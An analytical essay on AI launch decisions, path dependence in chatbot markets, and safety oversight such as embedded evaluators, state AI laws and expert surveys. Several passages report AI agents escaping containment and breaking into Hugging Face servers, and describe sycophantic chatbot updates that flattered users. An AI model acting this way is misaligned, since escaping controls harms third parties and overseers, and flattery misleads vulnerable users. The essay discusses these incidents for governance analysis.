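Whether a few months matter depends on how fast the models are improving. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, METR's time horizon, the length of tasks a model can handle, doubled about every seven months. At the pace METR measured in 2026, it doubles about every three and a half months, so a lab that far behind has a model that can handle tasks only about half as long as the leader's. By the same measure, three and a half months of extra preparation covers about twice as much change as it did in 2019, so there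 is less reason now to dismiss a decision because it only changed the timing.

### When an early lead lasts

The best-known argument that small events can have permanent effects comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) deals with technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In his model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some customers prefer A and others prefer B, but all of them value a technology more if more earlier customers have chosen it.

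Suppose that customers choose between technologies A and B, and that a customer's own preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds 1. While neither technology leads by more than 10 customers, people follow their own taste, and the lead drifts up and down with the order in which they arrive. Once A leads by 11, everyone chooses A, including people who prefer B, even if B is the better technology. It takes 121 customers on average for one technology to gain that lead. The first customer raises the chance that their choice will win from 50% to about 55%, and an early lead of five raises it to 73%.

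In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur warned that small events "are not always averaged away". But if a technology gets worse as more people use it, for example because it becomes crowded, customers drift back to the other one and early luck stops mattering. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* finds that in this case the market never reaches a point of no return.

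An urn gives a simpler picture of why early events count for more, though it is again only an illustration. The urn holds one red ball and one blue. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. On average, each draw adds colours in the proportions already there, so red's expected final share always equals its current share. That share starts at 50% and rises to 67% if the first ball drawn is red, because the urn then holds two red and one blue. If the urn starts with 50 of each instead, a first red draw raises red's expected share only to about 50.5%.

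In November 2022, few people had ever talked to a good chatbot, so the market looked more like the urn with two balls. ChatGPT got the first draw, and it still had more than 900 million users in 2026, long after OpenAI had lost its clear lead in model quality. Increasing returns from habit and a famous name would produce this pattern. Amodei's view that Anthropic probably gave up the consumer lead by waiting is at least consistent with that explanation.

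The evidence is mixed, though, because chatbots are easy to swap. Somebody who leaves ChatGPT for Claude can type the same questions. Fletcher and Vu Khan note that Claude went to the top of the App Store in early 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and OpenAI accepted a deal. Downloads don't always bring lasting customers, but people can evidently switch quickly. Popularity can also hurt a company when chips are scarce. ChatGPT crashed repeatedly in its first weeks, and in 2026 OpenAI had to turn away new subscribers to its $200 plan. As in the crowded case, the effect of early luck fades when a leader runs out of computing power and loses customers to its rivals.

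Software built on a model is probably harder to replace. Programmers designed their tools around LLaMA and kept using them for later models. Fletcher and Vu Khan suggest that selling GPT-3 through an API had a similar effect, since a customer who has built a product on one company's API has to pay to move it. They call this a hypothesis and give no figures for the cost of moving.

Belief in lock-in may matter as much as lock-in itself. Arthur found that customers can make lock-in more likely by trying to guess what others will choose, and companies can do the same. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four top journals turned down his theory over six years, but Silicon Valley had embraced it by the 1990s. An executive who thinks an early leader will keep the market has a reason to launch in two weeks instead of four months, even if customers turn out to be less loyal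 than the theory predicts.

Dafoe thinks people often exaggerate path dependence, and that the technologies that won were usually better value. The history of the chat window is consistent with his view. ChatGPT made it the standard way to use a language model, but engineers at Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI had all built chatbots before ChatGPT succeeded, so the format would probably have become standard anyway. The $20 price and the rules attached to API access look much more accidental. Small decisions seem to have had more effect on details like these, some of which lasted for years, than on the basic form of the product.

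### Who led, and who came to harm

Claims about final outcomes are the boldest and the hardest to support, and *Pathways to AGI* contains many of them. Fletcher and Vu Khan, of the University of Salford, work backwards from AI products that became dominant, listing what made each one possible. They look for "leverage nodes", small changes with large later effects, and conclude that some of the most important were management decisions about openness, ownership and deployment, not technical breakthroughs. This is plausible, and in the more speculative parts they carefully mark their guesses as hypotheses.

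Their chapters on individual companies are less careful. They write that if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021 in a form like ChatGPT, the AI industry would now be "unrecognisable" and Anthropic "would be unlikely to exist". But they date Anthropic's founding to February 2021, before that release would have happened. Anthropic might have failed to raise money in a market that Google dominated, but they don't make that argument.

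Their story also depends on five steps. Google would have had to release LaMDA, the public would have had to like it more than it liked BlenderBot, and Google would have had to keep it running after the first embarrassing answers, which Meta did not do with Galactica. Google would then have had to stay ahead, and investors would have had to give up on its rivals. Each added step makes the story more convincing but less likely. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole story would have a 33% chance.

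Fletcher and Vu Khan also describe every open-weight model since GPT-3, including Meta's LLaMA and the models of the French company Mistral, as effectively a response to OpenAI's decision to sell access through an API. That is right for EleutherAI, whose founders said so. But Meta had its own reasons, having given away its AI software for years. A model's release after OpenAI's decision, even in the same industry, is not enough to show that the decision caused it.

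A weaker version of the claim about LaMDA holds up. Google had the model, the money and more users than anyone, but it refused when two of its engineers asked to put up a public demo. If any small decision could have changed which company led the consumer market, it was that refusal. Its effect is very uncertain, since LaMDA in 2021 had not been through the training that made ChatGPT so helpful in conversation.

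Arguments for convergence are least useful for explaining who was harmed. Somebody was bound to release a popular chatbot, and some vulnerable people would have relied on it too much, but not necessarily the same people or in the same conversations. When OpenAI replaced the flattering HH update with GG in April 2025, no rival was forcing it to choose GG over an older version. An older version would also have flattered users to some extent, but the difference between it and GG could still have been serious for some of the people who spent that summer talking to GPT-4o for hours a day. Nobody can identify those people, and data on industry trends would not reveal them.

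### Famous decisions and forgotten ones

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Most of OpenAI's own staff greatly underestimated how successful ChatGPT would be. Its success seems obvious now because the page was free, the model was helpful and screenshots were easy to share, but anyone who thinks so has reason to doubt that they would have foreseen it.

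Hindsight can also make old predictions look better than they were. In November 2025, Quartz wrote that the Google engineer's leaked 2023 memo now read "more like prophecy". The engineer was right that leads would be short, but also predicted that open-source developers would eventually overtake the big companies and called the industry's obsession with scale misguided. Google was the company pressing its advantage when Quartz published its article.

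The same bias can make a decision look more powerful than it was. The choices that get interviews, lawsuits and books are the ones that came before something important. Fletcher and Vu Khan's method has this problem because it works backwards from dominant products. Everything on the path to a success looks necessary, and the many similar choices that led nowhere never appear. A fairer test starts with a group of similar decisions, chosen without regard to what followed, and counts how many mattered.

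OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o are one such group. The company released five major ones in about a year, and staff presumably approved them in much the same way. It withdrew one, and if GG was also one of the five, two are known to have caused trouble. A history that covered only HH would suggest that approving a routine update is extremely dangerous, when most of the updates drew little notice. The rate of trouble is still alarming for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and the other updates may have caused quiet harm that nobody recorded.

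The chatbot boom could also have started earlier, but the public ignored both InstructGPT and the chatbot that OpenAI demonstrated at Microsoft's 2022 developer conference. In each case, a few people had decided to show the world something close to the product that later took off.

The LLaMA leak can be compared with Musk's xAI publishing the weights of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model, in March 2024 under a licence that let anyone use it for almost anything. Fletcher and Vu Khan think the Grok-1 release had little lasting value. Size explains this better than the reason they give, which is that xAI supplied no system card, usage guidelines or research. The person who posted LLaMA on 4chan supplied no guidelines either. The smallest LLaMA fits on a laptop, while Grok-1 takes up about 157 gigabytes even with each weight stored in 4 bits. Grok-1 also arrived when people already had several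 good open models to choose from. In both cases, the effect depended mostly on what people could do with the weights at the time.

Some decisions changed much less than the people behind them had hoped. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Musk signed it, and four months later he formally launched xAI to train such models. Fletcher and Vu Khan infer that the letter was a competitive move rather than a genuine expression of concern. That may be a fair judgement of Musk, but most of the thousands of other signatories had no AI company to promote. No leading lab paused in response to the letter. OpenAI did stop training its most capable models in August 2026 and again in September, after its own agents had got past the restrictions meant to contain them.

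## What lets a safety concern change a launch

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after something had gone wrong. People who object before anything goes wrong have a harder time, and they lost in most of the cases since 2019. Their chances seem to depend on whether anyone has the authority to stop the launch, whether a test can produce evidence for their concern, how early they speak up, and whether outsiders would find out if managers ignored them.

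### How NASA got used to a warning sign

The most thorough study of an overruled warning is about the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning because they feared the forecast cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers talked privately and withdrew the advice. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

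The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent almost ten years on the case and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Engineers had been finding damaged seals since 1981, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they studied the problem, concluded that the joint would still hold and recorded the risk as acceptable. As more shuttles came back safely, they accepted worse damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

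Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Staff were comfortable with ChatGPT's known faults in 2022 partly because earlier models had the same ones. In April 2025, GG was still sycophantic but seemed balanced compared with HH, the update it replaced. If a company judges each model against the last, it can accept slightly more of the same fault each time.

The comparison has limits. Vaughan could read thousands of pages of NASA's records, while outsiders have few records from inside the labs, so they can't trace how staff came to accept a fault. NASA also had years to get used to one joint, whereas Google's rushed review of Bard took a few months, which looks more like hurry. And OpenAI could withdraw a bad chatbot update within a day or so, which makes it more reasonable to launch with some doubts. But a lab can't recall published weights or undo an agent's break-in to someone's servers.

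### Someone who can say no

An objection has the most force when a launch needs approval from a particular person or group. People who can only give their opinion can be overruled even when they are right, as were the testers who disliked the flattering April 2025 update.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned after the company, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon halted the project at about the same time. Publicity probably stopped the project when the board's advice could not, though Axon was also facing wider criticism.

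A company can get around a veto by arguing that the veto does not apply. Google called Bard an experiment, and Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's review. Anyone with the power to stop a launch therefore also needs the power to decide what counts as a launch. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by requiring a review before employees can use a model.

The person with the veto may also be under the same pressure as everyone else. Thiokol's managers had the authority to stand by their engineers' advice, but their company depended on NASA's business. A company's directors are further from that pressure, but they rely on management for information, as OpenAI's outside directors found in 2023.

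### A test that turns unease into a result

Thiokol's engineers could not quantify their concern about launching in the cold. They had seen the worst leak after the coldest launch, at 53°F, but also one after a launch at 75°F, so NASA could reply that the data did not show that cold caused the leaks. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in 2025, when they felt that something was wrong but the A/B results were good.

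A test helps most if the company has said beforehand what it will do about a bad result. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, its framework already required precautions for a model with critical hacking abilities, so nobody had to convince the company that the danger mattered.

But OpenAI wrote that framework, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and its dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what the framework's wording meant. A company can also train a model to do well on a test without making it safer. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether labs have done this with their alignment benchmarks. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control.

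Some dangers have no test because nobody has listed them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations do not systematically work out how people could misuse their systems. A company can then truthfully report that its model passed every test, even if the model has a danger nobody tested for. This was roughly OpenAI's situation with sycophancy in April 2025.

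### Before the date is fixed

Early in a project, a delay takes up some staff time. Once a company has announced a date, booked a venue and told its partners, the same delay costs money and embarrasses the company, so an objection needs much stronger evidence to succeed. Thiokol's engineers objected to the Challenger launch the night before it. OpenAI's testers began their final week of work on GPT-4o after employees had received invitations to the launch party.

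Even a month before release is too late to test for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues this about the Hugging Face break-in. Outside evaluators usually got the finished model shortly before its release, but OpenAI's agents broke into the servers much earlier in development, so even excellent final tests could not have prevented it.

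Raising a concern early also has a drawback, because there is less evidence to support it. Before a training run, staff can only predict what the model will be able to do, and managers can dismiss the prediction as speculation. Scheduling the review early also guarantees little if managers can reschedule everything else. A company could avoid some of this by announcing no launch date until the review results are in, or by promising to launch a fixed number of weeks after them. Timing isn't the only factor, though, since OpenAI released the April 2025 update that its testers disliked even though it had no known deadline.

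### Outsiders inside the labs

When managers expect someone outside the lab to review the record, they have a reason to take an objection seriously, and the person who objected has someone else to raise it with. Until recently, outside testers of OpenAI's models had little freedom to serve as that outside check. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract terms that required testers to submit their work for written approval before publishing it.

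After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to do more. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

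METR published its first results from this access on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times and taken no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about double the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This may be true, and it would be a good safety reason, but readers have to take both organisations' word for it.

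The public still learned something from the arrangement that it would not otherwise have known. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it sounded much more reassuring than the private wording. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

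OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
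| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is supposed to be able to halt a release, so giving it the full findings may matter more than the public report.

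The most restrictive terms cover conversations with employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee therefore could not report an ignored warning to Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

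Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI's testers discussed sycophancy on Slack in April 2025, so an assessor without access could easily have missed their doubts.

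Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but those examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change what it does. None of these evaluators can delay a launch. They can make it more embarrassing for a lab to ignore a warning, as long as the lab keeps giving them access. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them.

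### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. Google's three-week delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card would now be legally risky. The law can therefore delay a launch until the report is ready, but it doesn't require an official to approve the model.

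SB 53 also bars companies from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the whistleblowers it protects, and it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A tester who thought a chatbot was too flattering would probably have to look to other laws for protection.

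New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for companies above the same revenue threshold. It also requires published frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without that ban. Legislators had already dropped whistleblower protections from the bill. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, with yearly independent audits of large frontier developers required from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An annual audit can show that a company skipped a review, but usually only after the launch.

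California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to the same amount for a first violation. That is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company these duties cover. A company is unlikely to delay an important launch to avoid such a fine, though it might do so to avoid the publicity or a lawsuit.

The EU's AI Act is much stronger, and it is the only one of these four laws that lets officials keep a model from customers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU whistleblower rules cover people who report violations of the Act. Companies do not need the Commission's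 permission before launching, however, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers incidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### What experts recommend

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on which safety measures labs should adopt. The researchers invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. Respondents from labs were the most favourable, with an average rating of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics.

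Lab staff may have agreed with the survey's proposals more than other respondents did because they understood the risks best, or because agreeing did not commit them to anything. Only 4.5% of all ratings expressed any disagreement, so the survey is not much help in deciding what to do first. Treating updates much like new models was one of the less popular proposals, with almost 14% disagreeing, though it might have caught the problem with the April 2025 update.

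In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures and four kinds of risk, from chemical and biological weapons to bias. They also asked the experts to pick their preferred combinations of measures. Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreeing that it would work, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before deployment got 70% to 86%, outside audits 62% to 87% and whistleblower protections 66% to 75%. Limits set by a third party, which would halt development or deployment at once if crossed, would do the most to stop a launch but had less support, at 51% to 78%.

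Only about six of the 76 worked in industry. More importantly, the survey assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would check. Voluntary programmes like those at Anthropic and OpenAI don't fully meet any of these assumptions. Both surveys also measured opinions, and nobody has compared launches at labs with these measures to launches at labs without them.

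### The case against more gates

A lab that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab has 60% of users and harms two in a million of them, while a careless rival has 40% and harms four in a million. The average across all users is 2.8 in a million. If a longer review halves the careful lab's rate but drives 10% of all users to the rival, the average still falls to 2.5. The review raises the average only if the careful lab loses more than 20% of all users.

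Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many people switch to another lab's model because of it, and how much it improves the delayed model. A few weeks of testing seems unlikely to drive many users away, though that becomes more plausible as progress speeds up. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that models can handle grows by about 30% in six weeks. The risk is more serious when caution lasts for years. Google held back LaMDA for so long that two of its leading engineers left and launched a chatbot elsewhere. Rules that apply to every lab reduce this risk, which is an argument for laws over voluntary promises.

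Formal reviews can also become mere paperwork. Vaughan found that NASA's elaborate review system helped make the damaged seals acceptable, because each review treated the previous sign-off as official fact. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that other teams may check less carefully if they expect an ethics board to do it.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a safety review affects launches or is only a formality. If careful reviewers reject one launch in 20 on average, they still have a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row, so an unbroken run of approvals proves little. Records of how often reviewers demanded changes and what happened to their objections would be more informative, but companies seldom publish them.

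All these measures also need people inside a lab who are willing to object. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged such people to leave in his essay of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. OpenAI's history gives them some reason to leave, including the chips it refused its Superalignment team and the firings of 2026. Staff who stay also help to build the models, and their presence can make a lab look more careful than it is.

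If all the employees worried about safety left, the labs would probably carry on with fewer people able to recognise a problem. Embedded evaluators would also lose employees who, as Von Arx told NPR, "help you find your blind spots". Whether they should stay probably depends on the job. Someone who can block a launch or design its tests has more reason to stay than someone whose reports nobody has to read.

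People who leave one at a time are also easy to replace. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, but they had a job offer from Microsoft and were not protesting about safety. Safety researchers are a much smaller group, so they would need many colleagues to join them before a similar threat could stop a launch.
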